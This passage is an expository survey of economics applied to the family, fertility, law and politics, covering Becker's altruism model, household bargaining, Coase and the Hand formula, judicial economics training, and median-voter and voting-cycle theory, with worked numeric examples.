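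Bergstrom writes that the theorem fails in models that make "slight concessions toward realism". Suppose the daughter also cares about free time. If she works half time, she earns only 20,000 dollars, but the extra leisure makes each dollar she spends worth 30 percent more to her. Her father, who cares equally about a one percent gain in his well-being and in hers, still divides the money evenly, so each gets 40,000 of the family's 80,000 dollars. Her share is worth as much to her as 52,000 dollars would be if she worked full time, so she works half time.

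Both would be better off if she worked full time and ended up with 53,000 dollars, leaving him 47,000. But she knows that once she has earned her full salary, he would rather divide the money evenly. Bergstrom lists other failures. A child may spend too much now instead of saving, expecting a parent to help later. The theorem can also break down when a family has to decide whether to move house or have a child.

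Bergstrom worked out exactly when selfish children will act in the family's interest. Each child's utility must have the form

$$u_i = A(a)\,x_i + B_i(a),$$

where $x_i$ is the child's spending and $a$ stands for what everyone in the family does. What people do may change the value of a dollar, $A$, but it must change it equally for everyone. The daughter's leisure breaks this condition because it makes money more valuable to her and not to her father. Few families are likely to meet the condition exactly, so altruism at the top isn't enough to make a family behave like one person.

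By 1992 Becker claimed only that the theorem held "under some conditions", and he admitted that he and many other economists had relied too heavily on altruism. He had begun to study guilt instead. He suggested that parents who expect to need help in old age may raise their children to feel guilty about refusing it.

### Who gets the child benefit

The example of the generous father has another implication, which is easier to test. If the government takes $5,000 from him and gives it to his daughter, he cuts his gift from $10,000 to $5,000, and each of them still spends $50,000. Becker drew this conclusion himself. The same result follows if a husband and wife share one utility function, an assumption economists call the unitary model. Pollak explains that under this model, a couple's spending depends on their total income from sources other than work, not on which of them receives it.

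It is usually hard to tell whether a family's spending depends on which spouse receives the income, because wives with their own money may differ from other wives in many ways. A British reform provided a better test. In the late 1970s the government phased out a tax allowance that had mainly raised fathers' take-home pay, and instead paid a larger cash benefit to mothers. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) used a national survey of family spending and found strong evidence that families shifted their spending towards women's and children's clothing, relative to men's clothing, at the time of the reform.

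A family with a single set of preferences would have no reason to change its spending in this way. It chooses what to buy based on prices and its total income, and moving money from the husband's pay packet to the wife's purse changes neither. The name "child benefit" might explain why parents spent more on their children, but not why women's clothing gained too. Married couples without children, whom the reform didn't affect, showed no similar shift, which suggests that changes in fashion or clothing prices weren't the cause.

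Economists had already begun to build models in which spouses have different preferences and bargain. In the early 1980s, Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown, and separately Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney, applied John Nash's theory of bargaining to marriage. The couple chooses the outcome that maximizes

$$(U_h - T_h)(U_w - T_w),$$

where $U_h$ and $U_w$ are the utilities of husband and wife, and $T_h$ and $T_w$, their threat points, are what each would get if they failed to agree.

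If the couple has 100 dollars to divide, but without an agreement he would have 50 and she would have 20, then cooperation is worth an extra 30. They split this equally if each cares only about money, so he gets 65 and she gets 35. If 10 dollars of his income is paid to her instead, their threat points (what each would have without an agreement) become 40 and 30, so he gets 55 and she gets 45. The total is the same, but she has more to spend, as the British data suggest.

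In the first bargaining models, the threat was divorce. Lundberg and Pollak later proposed that it could be an unhappy marriage, in which each spouse does little beyond the tasks that custom assigns to them. This fits the British case better, because a benefit that a mother controls within the marriage can strengthen her position even if her prospects after a divorce stay the same. Pierre-André Chiappori's "collective" model assumes less about how couples bargain. It assumes only that they reach an outcome where neither spouse could be made better off without making the other worse off, and it lets the weight on each spouse's wishes depend on things such as who receives the income.

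### Feminist objections

Bargaining models partly answered feminist economists' objection that Becker's harmonious family left out power. Bergmann put this objection most sharply in *Becker's Theory of the Family: Preposterous Conclusions* (1995). She criticized his argument that women can gain when men may have several wives, because competition for brides raises what a man has to offer. The argument works if the bride receives the offer and can refuse it, but if her father arranges the marriage and keeps the bride price, she may gain nothing from the competition.

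Marianne Ferber and Julie Nelson objected to the method as well as the conclusions. They edited *Beyond Economic Man* (1993), whose contributors argued that economics had modeled people on an independent, self-sufficient man and had neglected dependence and care. In her chapter, the sociologist Paula England noted that economists conveniently assumed selfishness in markets and altruism at home. People who are capable of both can also exploit a wife and, presumably, care about their colleagues.

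Becker defended his approach by arguing that people who maximize may be loyal or spiteful as well as selfish, and that no rival theory was as general. The first point is fair, but it leaves England's question open, because someone still has to say when to assume altruism. Bargaining models explain power between spouses better, though they usually take as given the customs that determine what each spouse can threaten. Lazear thought that even sociologists, who had at first resisted Becker's ideas about the family, had "given some ground".

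### Fewer children, more spent on each

Becker's family economics had its greatest influence on the study of births. In country after country, as incomes rose, families went from having five or six children to having two or three. This seemed to contradict economic theory, since people who get richer usually buy more of what they like. Becker proposed in 1960 that parents care about both the number of their children and their "quality", by which he meant how much parents invest in each child. The two compete for the family's money, because better schooling costs more when there are more children to send to school, and another child costs more when every child gets a good education.

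Doepke and colleagues set out a standard version. A parent with potential earnings $w$ spends a share $\varphi$ of their time on each child and can buy schooling at price $p$. Children have some skills, $\theta$, without any schooling, $\gamma$ measures the return to education, and $\delta$ is the weight the parent puts on children. The best number of children is

$$n = \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\varphi - p\theta/w}.$$

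Suppose all parents have the same tastes, each child takes a tenth of the parent's time, $\delta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, and the skills a child has without schooling are equivalent to 400 dollars of schooling. A parent with potential earnings of 10,000 dollars then has 4.2 children on average and spends 200 dollars on each child's schooling. A parent with potential earnings of 20,000 dollars has 3.1 children and spends 1,200 dollars on each, and one with 40,000 dollars has 2.8 children and spends 3,200 dollars on each.

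The formula works better for comparing families within a country than for comparing countries. When a whole country gets richer, teachers' wages rise too, so $p$ rises with $w$ and the number of children stays the same. The model can explain the long historical decline in fertility only if the return to education rises as economies develop.

In a second model, the mother's wage is central. If she provides all the child care and we ignore schooling, the best number of children is proportional to $1 + w_m/w_f$, where $w_m$ is the husband's wage and $w_f$ the wife's. This equals 3 when women earn half as much as men and 2.25 when they earn 80 percent as much, so births fall by a quarter. American women's relative earnings rose by about that much over a century in which birth rates fell steeply.

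The baby boom after the Second World War is harder to explain. Spending on schooling kept rising while families grew, which the trade-off between number and quality doesn't predict. Doepke and colleagues favour the explanation that women who had taken jobs during the war kept them, leaving fewer openings for younger women, who married and had children earlier. Allied countries that had drawn women into war work had much larger baby booms than neutral ones.

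### Why rich countries stopped fitting the theory

In 1980, rich countries where more women worked had fewer births, with a correlation of about −0.5. Doepke and colleagues found that within a decade the correlation had become about +0.75, and it was still positive, though weaker, in later data. By 2000, the richer members of the OECD, a group of mostly high-income countries, also had slightly higher birth rates than the poorer ones. In the United States, women with postgraduate degrees had begun having more children than women with only a bachelor's degree.

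The trade-off between the number of children and their education has also become hard to find. Studies in Norway and Israel looked at twin births, which give parents an extra child they didn't plan, and found that the extra child had little or no effect on how much schooling children got. In such countries the state pays for most schooling, and few parents give up a child's wages by keeping the child in school.

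Price theory can explain part of the reversal. A woman who earns more than a nanny can buy child care, and a raise then makes her richer without making a child much more expensive. In American cities where immigration made child care cheaper, highly educated women had more children. But this explanation requires a model in which mothers don't have to provide all the care, which makes fathers and the state important too.

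A model that gives the family one set of preferences can't represent a couple who disagree about having another baby. Doepke and colleagues describe surveys in eleven high-income countries which found that couples often disagree about this, and rarely have another baby unless both want it. Women are more often the ones opposed where men do little child care. Fertility was at least 1.8 births per woman in each of the five countries where men do the most housework and child care, and below 1.5 in each of the five where they do the least.

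In a related explanation, the Harvard economist Claudia Goldin argues in *The Downside of Fertility* (2025) that women gained independence faster than men gave up traditional roles. A woman who doubts that her husband will share the work may delay having children or have none. Goldin says men should "credibly signal" that they will be dependable fathers (Fortune, 2026). Norway is hard to explain this way, because fathers there do an unusually large share of the child care, yet the birth rate fell from nearly 2 children per woman in 2009 to about 1.4 in the early 2020s.

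Recent researchers have more often treated the older theory as incomplete than as false. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) consider explanations in Becker's tradition well suited to the fall in births during economic development, but not to the differences among rich countries in recent decades. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, reach a similar conclusion from evidence on the effects of policy. Studies of paid leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria found no effect on how many children women eventually had. Giving $8,500 to every American household with a woman of childbearing age might raise births per woman from 1.62 to 1.69 at most.

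Parents still respond to money. When American house prices rose by 10,000 dollars in the 2000s, births rose by 5 percent among homeowners, who had become richer, and fell by 2.4 percent among non-owners. Kearney and Levine argue that such effects are too small to explain the long decline in births. They attribute it to "shifting priorities", meaning that young adults now put careers, friends and travel ahead of parenthood.

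Becker distrusted this kind of explanation as circular, but Kearney and Levine have some independent evidence. Workers have fewer children when their colleagues do, and Brazilian soap operas about small families reduced births. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 71 percent of Americans called an enjoyable career very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while only 26 percent said the same about having children. But a single survey can't show that priorities have shifted.

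An economist who wants to keep preferences fixed can explain falling births by saying that the alternatives to parenthood got better. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026) takes this approach to Japan. In its model, improvements in leisure technology account for 73 percent of the past decade's fall in births, but only 21 percent of the fall in marriage. Asking successive generations the same questions at the same age would help to separate changes in preferences from changes in the alternatives.

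## Why did lawyers and judges adopt economic reasoning?

In 1960 American lawyers used economics mainly in antitrust, taxation and the regulation of industries such as railways, where the law dealt openly with prices and costs. By 1990 law professors were also applying it to accidents, contracts, property and crime, and about two in five federal judges had taken a course in it. The people behind this change, which came to be called law and economics, wanted to explain the law as well as improve it. The evidence that they won lawyers over is much stronger than the evidence that they explained what courts do, or that judges who listened to them made better decisions.

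### Coase's rancher and farmer

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960), a British economist then at the University of Virginia, argued that harm runs in both directions. Smoke from a factory harms the neighbours, but stopping the smoke harms the factory and its customers, so the choice should depend on which harm is worse. Coase was objecting to the standard advice, which most economists thought had solved the problem, to make the owner pay for the damage, tax the smoke or keep factories out of the area.

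His main example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. The crop sells for 1 dollar a ton, and a fence would cost 9 dollars a year. The first steer destroys 1 ton a year, the second another 2, the third another 3 and the fourth another 4. Coase didn't give the profit on the cattle, so suppose it falls with each steer, as in the table, and that a fifth would earn nothing.

| Steer | Extra profit | Extra crop damage | Net gain |
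|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | $5 | $1 | $4 |
| Second | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| Third | $2 | $3 | −$1 |
| Fourth | $1 | $4 | −$3 |

Together, the neighbours do best with two steers, which earn 9 dollars and do 3 dollars of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he stops at two, because a third would earn him 2 dollars but cost him 3. He ends up with 6 dollars and the farmer loses nothing.

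If the rancher doesn't have to pay, he wants to keep four steers and earn 12 dollars. The farmer would then put up the fence for 9 dollars to save 10 dollars' worth of crops. But both do better if the farmer pays the rancher to give up two steers. The last two steers earn the rancher only 3 dollars, so he will give them up for anything more than that. The farmer will pay up to 6, because with two steers and no fence he loses 3 dollars instead of 9. If they agree on 4, the rancher ends up with 13 dollars and the farmer loses 7. The herd size and the joint gain of 6 dollars are the same as when the rancher has to pay, so the legal rule changes only who gets the money.

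Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who has which rights, people will use their resources in the same way no matter who is legally liable. The strong version also assumes that changes in wealth don't alter what people want, which is safer to assume about firms than about households.

Sometimes the farmer should stop planting. In another of Coase's examples, a field yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, and the cattle next door destroy $3 worth of the crop. A rancher who is liable for the damage would pay up to $3 for the field to stand empty, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. If they could not bargain and a court awarded compensation each year, the farmer would keep planting a crop worth less than the combined cost of cultivation and cattle damage.

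Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". When the rancher isn't liable, the deal over the herd raises the joint gain from 3 dollars (12 dollars of profit less 9 for the fence) to 6. If negotiating, writing a contract and checking the size of the herd cost more than 3 dollars, there will be no deal, and the result is four steers and a fence. The choice of liability rule then matters a good deal. Coase concluded that courts should understand the economic consequences of their decisions when people can't easily bargain around them. He thought economists overrated government regulation, but he accepted that it might work best for a problem like smoke, which affects too many people for them to negotiate.

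### Accidents and the cost of preventing them

Bargaining is hardest over accidents, because a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit. Richard Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, recalls that economists and lawyers had once asked only how best to compensate victims. In 1961 Guido Calabresi of Yale, who had not yet seen Coase's article, began to ask how liability would change people's behaviour. Posner, a Chicago law professor who became a federal judge in 1981, did more than anyone else to spread the economic analysis of law.

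*The Costs of Accidents* (Calabresi 1970) takes it as axiomatic that accident law should minimize the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. The simplest way to do that is to put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the person who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986) gives an example from California. In 1850 the state had many cattle and few crops, so it was cheaper to fence the crops than the herds, and the legislature let farmers recover damages only if they had built a proper fence. As farming spread, legislators reversed the rule in one county after another. In 1915 they made livestock owners liable in most of the state, but kept the old rule in six thinly populated northern counties. This pattern fits Calabresi's principle, but it could also have arisen because cattlemen lost political power wherever farmers outnumbered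 them.

Posner credits Calabresi's book with giving law professors who had never studied economics an easy introduction to economic reasoning. But the two disagreed about negligence, the rule that someone who causes an accident pays only if he was careless. Calabresi called the system "absurd". Posner complained that Calabresi had offered no replacement and had not looked at how the system worked in practice. Posner thought negligence law already contained the right calculation, and his favourite statement of it came from a case about a barge.

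In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour while a tug was moving other boats nearby. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody noticed the leak. The appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner was partly to blame. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

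$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of an accident without it and $L$ the loss if the accident happens.

Suppose an unattended barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking on a working day, the barge and its cargo are worth 30,000 dollars, and an attendant costs 10 dollars a day. The expected loss is 30 dollars a day, so the owner should pay for the attendant. In a quiet berth where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only 3 dollars a day, so the owner doesn't need to pay for one.

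No attendant can prevent every sinking, so economists compare the cost of each extra precaution with the harm it prevents. An attendant who cuts the risk from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 prevents 24 dollars of expected loss for 10 dollars. A second attendant who would cut it further to 1 in 10,000 would prevent only 3 dollars of expected loss, so the owner isn't negligent for doing without him.

Hand himself put no numbers into the formula. He held only that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and he left open whether local custom should settle the matter at night. The company had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. In five decades as a federal judge, Hand mentioned the test in just eleven opinions.

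To apply the formula to injuries and deaths, someone has to put a price on them. Posner infers the price from how much money people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra 500 dollars to face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, that implies a value of 5 million dollars per life. The median estimate in American studies available in 2003 was about 7 million. At that value, a railing that removes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth up to 70 dollars. Poor workers usually accept less money for the same risk, so the formula requires less care towards the poor unless a court uses one average for everyone.

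### Did judges follow economics without knowing it?

Posner claimed that judges had been making Hand's calculation decades before Hand wrote it down. For "A Theory of Negligence" (1972), he read about 1,500 American appeals decisions from 1875 to 1905 and argued that they mostly followed the formula. He later extended this argument to the common law as a whole, meaning the rules that judges build up case by case. According to his efficiency thesis, the best way to explain those rules is to assume that judges were trying to maximize society's wealth, even though they wrote about duty, fault and rights.

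Coase had similarly noticed that English judges deciding whether a noise or smell was a nuisance considered whether the neighbourhood was full of tanneries or private houses. But he also found judges relying on doctrines that had nothing to do with economics. In a dispute over a pub that ventilated its cellar through a neighbour's well, the court presumed that someone had long ago granted the pub a right to do so. Coase thought this doctrine "about as relevant as the colour of the judge's eyes" to the question of whether beer or fresh air was worth more.

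If judges don't think like economists, something else has to push the law towards efficiency, and in 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest proposed that litigants do. A wasteful rule costs people more, so they have more reason to challenge it in court. Suppose someone challenges a wasteful rule every 5 years and an efficient one every 20, and judges decide each challenge by tossing a coin. A wasteful rule then survives for 10 years on average and an efficient one for 40, so the law is efficient 80 percent of the time. But the people who lose from a rule may each lose too little to sue, while an insurance company with thousands of similar cases can choose which ones to fight.

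The efficiency thesis is also hard to test. Judges rarely mention costs and benefits, and an economist who looks hard enough can usually find some hidden cost that makes a decision look efficient. Legal scholars who reread the negligence cases found that courts seldom used Hand's test and more often asked what the parties owed each other. Posner cites better evidence for a narrower claim, that liability for negligence reduces accidents, partly by raising careless drivers' insurance premiums. This evidence shows that the law affects behaviour, but not that judges chose the most efficient rule.

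### Cattle in Shasta County

Robert Ellickson, a law professor at Stanford, studied real ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, in the far north of California. Since 1945 the county's elected board had been able to "close the range" in particular areas, which made cattle owners there liable for damage on unfenced land. Elsewhere they generally weren't liable. The board had used this power dozens of times, so the county contained areas under each of the two rules that Coase had compared. Ellickson interviewed 73 people, mostly in 1982, including 28 landowners as well as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials.

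The rule made no difference to how people dealt with stray cattle, just as the Coase theorem predicts. But nobody was bargaining over legal rights. Almost everyone believed that owners were responsible for their animals, regardless of the law. Someone who found a stray cow telephoned its owner, who apologized and came to fetch it. If the cow was awkward to separate from the finder's own herd, the finder might feed it for months and never ask for money.

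People kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom for cattle, water, fences and other favours. One man lost hay worth 300 to 500 dollars to a neighbour's herd and turned down replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt. Owners who didn't control their animals faced gossip first, and then threats to kill the cattle. Some people carried out these threats, even though doing so was a crime. One rancher said he had castrated a bull that kept trespassing, after warning a law enforcement official, who promised to have "deaf ears".

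In most years nobody in the county sued over trespassing livestock. Insurance adjusters settled claims without checking whether the range was open or closed. Lawyers and judges knew less than the landowners about which areas were closed, and they wrongly assumed that a cattle owner in a closed area was liable only if he had been negligent.

Ellickson concluded that the law had no effect "not because transaction costs are low, but because transaction costs are high". Learning and enforcing the law costs more than a few days' grass is worth, and neighbours who expect to deal with each other for years have easier ways to keep order. The 28 landowners he studied were not a random sample and were probably older and better off than average. But many of them had just lived through a fierce political fight over closing the range, so they knew the law unusually well and still ignored it.

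The result applies best to people with a long future together. Ellickson found only two local disputes in which a victim had turned to a lawyer, and the people in both were poorly integrated into local society. Even among good neighbours, mutual tolerance is less beneficial to someone who owns few animals and mostly suffers from other people's. Ellickson went on to propose that the customs of close-knit groups tend to maximize the group's wealth. *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of his later book in *Reason*, objected that he hadn't explained where such customs come from or why they should be efficient.

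Ellickson thought his findings fit Coase's broader idea that people arrange their affairs to their mutual advantage. But he suspected that scholars of law and society, who study how people use the law in daily life, would have predicted the findings better than economists. One of those scholars, Stewart Macaulay, had reported in 1963 that Wisconsin businessmen often settled disputes without referring to their contracts. Ellickson said that economists and law-and-society scholars rarely read each other's work and had a low opinion of each other.

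### How economists won over antitrust

Despite its problems as an explanation, economic reasoning spread quickly and went furthest in antitrust. By the 1960s the Supreme Court was using the antitrust laws both to keep prices down and to protect small traders from larger, more efficient rivals. In 1966 it blocked a merger between two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had about 7.5 percent of the local market.

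The economist Aaron Director began teaching at the University of Chicago's law school in 1946, and his students included Robert Bork. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), Bork argued that antitrust law should serve only consumer welfare, which he equated with economic efficiency. The Supreme Court quoted the book the following year when it described the main antitrust statute as a "consumer welfare prescription".

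Economists from Chicago changed specific rules by finding innocent explanations for practices that courts had treated as abuses. Suppose a manufacturer forbids shops to sell its cameras below a set price. It may be helping the shops to run a cartel. But it may want to protect shops that employ knowledgeable staff, because customers could otherwise get advice there and then buy from a discounter. If both explanations are possible, a judge has to examine the effects of the practice. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 2007 and dropped a 1911 rule that automatically banned minimum resale prices.

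By 2018 judges were deciding nearly all merger and competition cases on the basis of consumer welfare, according to The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*. Critics argue that courts applying this standard focus too much on short-run prices and too little on the power of large firms. They had some success with the federal agencies, which in 2023 issued stricter merger guidelines that drew on Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. The Trump administration kept these guidelines in February 2025, but they don't bind judges, and courts still use the consumer welfare standard. Lawyers on both sides also now use economists to help argue their cases, so even if tougher enforcement returned, economics would still have a much larger role than it had in 1960.

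### Henry Manne's courses

Law professors and judges learned economics through organised teaching as well as by reading Coase. Henry Manne, a law professor with strong free-market views, first ran a course for law professors, and in 1974 he founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami. It later moved to Emory University and then to George Mason University, where Manne became dean of the law school and hired many scholars who shared his approach. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative charity, spent tens of millions of dollars on law and economics, much of it on programmes at leading law schools such as Harvard, Yale and Chicago. These jobs and programmes allowed young scholars to build careers in the subject without leaving law.

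The course for federal judges began in 1976 and ran once or twice a year until 1998. The center paid for about two weeks at a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Classes could last 13 hours a day and covered topics such as supply and demand, property rights, the Coase theorem, regulation and basic statistics. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, called the instruction "far more intense than the Florida sun".

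Much of the money came from business and conservative foundations. Manne wrote to eleven large corporations, appealing to their interest in antitrust, and each gave $10,000. By 1980 the center had 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, Ford and IBM. Some of these contributors regularly had cases before federal courts. Most of the judges the *Washington Post* interviewed that year said they hadn't known about the corporate money and that it wouldn't affect their decisions.

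The lecturers included liberals as well as conservatives, but the course was less politically balanced than that suggests. George Priest, who often taught on it, later wrote that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the time, liked to start with the case for legalizing drugs, while Paul Samuelson, his most prominent liberal rival, usually talked about personal investment.

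### Judges before and after the course

The best evidence on the course's effects comes from Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*. They matched attendance records to about 200,000 appeals court decisions and about a million criminal sentences. They then compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years, because judges who attended already differed from those who never did.

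The comparison works only if the timing of attendance had little to do with changes in a judge's views. The center admitted judges on a first-come, first-served basis, and the course was full from 1977 until the late 1980s, so judges who applied late often had to wait for a later session. Republican appointees were a little more likely to attend, but not significantly more likely to go early. Courts also assign cases largely at random, so it is unlikely that the trained judges simply got different cases.

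After the course, appeals judges voted against federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was about 8 points for non-drug crimes. For drug crimes, it was about 4 points and not statistically significant. Ash and colleagues connect this difference to Friedman's lectures. If they are right, judges absorbed the opinions of particular economists as well as a general method.

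Judges also began to write more like economists. Ash and colleagues measured how close the wording of each opinion was to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". The measure rose by about 0.3 standard deviations in the first few years after attendance, and by about half a standard deviation among judges who attended before 1987, when the ideas were newer. But the judges didn't use more statistical language, and may have used less, so they adopted economists' concepts without the methods for checking whether those concepts fit the facts.

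Ash and colleagues point out most of the weaknesses in the estimates themselves. Votes on labour and environmental cases were already shifting in the three years before judges attended, so some judges may have signed up because their views were changing. This earlier trend disappears under several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing each judge a separate trend, but Ash and colleagues don't claim to have ruled the problem out. They also can't rule out some kinds of earlier trend in sentencing.

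Another weakness is that the main results weight each year of each judge's work equally, however many cases it contained. If every case is weighted equally instead, the effect on imprisonment still holds, but the effects on language and agency votes do not. For language, at least, this is partly because the course had its greatest influence in the early years, when there were fewer cases. The results for language and agency votes do hold under a milder change that limits the most extreme weights.

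The evidence on antitrust, which had mattered so much to the donors, is weak. In their 2022 working paper, Ash and colleagues listed laxer antitrust enforcement among the effects of the course, but the abstract of the published article omits it. The main antitrust analysis used only about 100 cases.

Their estimate of the programme's total effect has also fallen sharply. An early version attributed 28 to 42 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism to the course, but the later figure is 10 percent. It assumes a cautious effect of 5 percentage points on the 40 percent of appeals judges who attended, which accounts for 2 points of the total 20-point rise. The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

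Ash and colleagues suggest that economics persuaded judges because it gave them one way to think about the many fields in which they have to decide cases. Naidu told The Intercept that "lots of domains of the law were a hot mess." The judges' letters support this explanation. One judge wrote that the course had given him a principled basis for deciding close cases, and another, a self-described social progressive, said it had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

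### Did judges decide better?

A judge can adopt a new way of reasoning without making better decisions. Ash and colleagues found that other judges did not cite a judge's opinions more often after that judge took the course. Michael Baye and Joshua Wright reported in 2011 that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economic training. This may be a sign of better decisions, but losing parties might also give up because many appeals judges have taken the same course.

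The change in sentencing is hard to call an improvement. Judges can't make punishment more certain, because they don't control how many offenders the police catch, and federal judges had limited freedom to impose the fines that Becker preferred. A judge who learned about deterrence could therefore apply it mainly through prison sentences, where the evidence for deterrence is weakest.

Philosophers made a more basic objection that judges shouldn't try to maximize wealth at all. In *Is Wealth a Value?*, Dworkin (1980) imagined a poor, sick man called Derek who owns a book that is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2, but only because he needs medicine. Amartya, who is rich, would pay $3 for it in case he wants to read it one day. If someone takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment, society's wealth rises by $1, because wealth here means what people are willing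 and able to pay. Dworkin argued that nothing has improved, so an increase in wealth can't be good in itself.

In *The Value of Wealth* (1980), Posner answered Dworkin and another critic, Anthony Kronman, and he developed his defence in other work from the same period. He argued that Derek and Amartya, the two people in Dworkin's example of the book, can easily trade, so a system designed to increase wealth would let them. Courts, in his view, should imitate the market only where trade is too costly, as between strangers on a road. This deals with the book example, but Dworkin's point also applies to road accidents if the people who gain are rich and the people who lose are poor.

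Posner also appealed to consent. If a negligence rule costs the average driver 600 dollars a year in insurance and a rule that always compensates the victim costs 700, drivers who don't know whether they will cause an accident or suffer one would choose the cheaper rule. Someone who is later injured and gets nothing from the other driver has already benefited from lower premiums. Dworkin replied that people haven't consented to a rule just because they would have chosen it. Posner's argument is most convincing when everyone faces similar risks. It hardly applies to someone who lives beside a factory and owns no shares in it, because he can expect to lose every year.

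Posner eventually gave up part of his position. In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990), he accepted that wealth maximization could not be a complete moral theory, since it might in principle permit slavery. He still recommended it to common-law judges as a practical guide, arguing that they have few good tools for redistributing money and that legislatures can do so through taxes.

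## What did economic models add to the study of politics?

Economists' tools reached the study of politics through two groups. Public choice, the study of voters, politicians and officials as self-interested choosers, was mainly the work of economists. Its home was Virginia, where the economist James Buchanan worked with Gordon Tullock, who had trained as a lawyer. Positive political theory grew up inside political science, at the University of Rochester in New York State. Its founder, William Riker, was a political scientist who had largely taught himself game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. ("Positive" here means that the theory describes politics and doesn't recommend anything.)

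Riker took over Rochester's political science department in 1962. The department was in poor shape, and in 1957 no student had chosen to major in the subject. According to Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, Riker sent his new colleagues a memo proposing a doctoral programme built on game theory, decision theory and statistics. He expected a long discussion, but they agreed at once. Many of the early students had degrees in mathematics, physics or engineering. The students read Arrow, Buchanan and Tullock, but also had to take traditional courses, including those of Richard Fenno, an expert on congressional committees.

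The two groups were on good terms. Riker reviewed Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* favourably, and in 1966 he followed them as president of what became the Public Choice Society. But Buchanan and Tullock wanted to recommend better constitutions, and they preferred Chicago-style price theory to the game theory that Riker taught.

Lazear counted political scientists' use of rational choice methods as a success for economic imperialism. Damiani notes that Rochester seems to have required training only in mathematics and statistics, not in economics. This looks more like political science importing a formal tool for its own purposes, although economists had written much of what the students read. The National Academies' *William Harrison Riker* calls positive political theory, which uses these methods, a mainstream approach to political science.

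### The voter in the middle

The Scottish economist Duncan Black hoped to do for politics what Adam Smith had done for markets, according to Aldrich's *Duncan Black*. Black's *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948) starts with a committee that chooses among several motions by majority vote.

Suppose five residents vote on the budget of the town library. Their favourite amounts, in thousands of dollars, are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, and each votes for whichever option is closer to their favourite. The median voter, the one in the middle, wants 40. Any higher amount loses to 40 because the median voter and the two who want less vote for 40, and any lower amount loses because the median voter and the two who want more do. So 40 beats every alternative, including the average of 46, and it would still win if the resident who wants 90 wanted 900 instead.

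The median voter theorem assumes that the options lie on a single line and that every voter has "single-peaked" preferences. This means each voter has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

The economist Anthony Downs applied the idea to elections in 1957. If one party proposes 40 and its rival proposes 70, the first party wins by three votes to two, so the rival has a reason to move towards 40. Two parties that care only about winning should therefore end up with nearly the same programme. In 1966 Otto Davis, an economist who had studied under Buchanan, and the statistician Melvin Hinich gave the first full mathematical treatment. They measured a voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate as

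$$L = (x-\theta)'A(x-\theta),$$

where $x$ lists the voter's favourite policy on each issue, $\theta$ lists the candidate's policies, and $A$ sets how much each issue matters. If there are two equally important issues, $L$ is the squared distance between the voter and the candidate on a map. With a single issue, Davis and Hinich proved that a candidate can do no better than to stand at the median.

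### Voting in circles

The result may not hold if preferences have more than one peak. Suppose three voters choose between low (A), medium (B) and high (C) spending on a local school.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voter 3 might be a parent who wants an excellent school but, failing that, would rather pay low taxes and use a private one. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

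The order of voting then decides the result. If the chair first puts A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If the chair starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. Starting with A against C leads to B. A chair who knows the three rankings can get any result she wants without breaking a rule.

Riker looked for such cycles in American history and often returned to a school construction bill that came before the House of Representatives in 1956. A majority seemed to favour the bill. The House then passed an amendment that limited the money to desegregated schools, with the help of members, mostly Republicans, who opposed the whole bill and wanted to split its supporters. Southern Democrats turned against the amended bill, and it failed. Riker saw a cycle in which majorities preferred the original bill to no bill, the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended one. The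 case shows how an amendment can kill a bill, but it is weaker evidence of a cycle. Because the amendment passed, the House didn't vote on the original bill. And if some Republicans supported the amendment only to defeat the bill, their votes don't show that a majority preferred the amended version.

### Arrow's theorem

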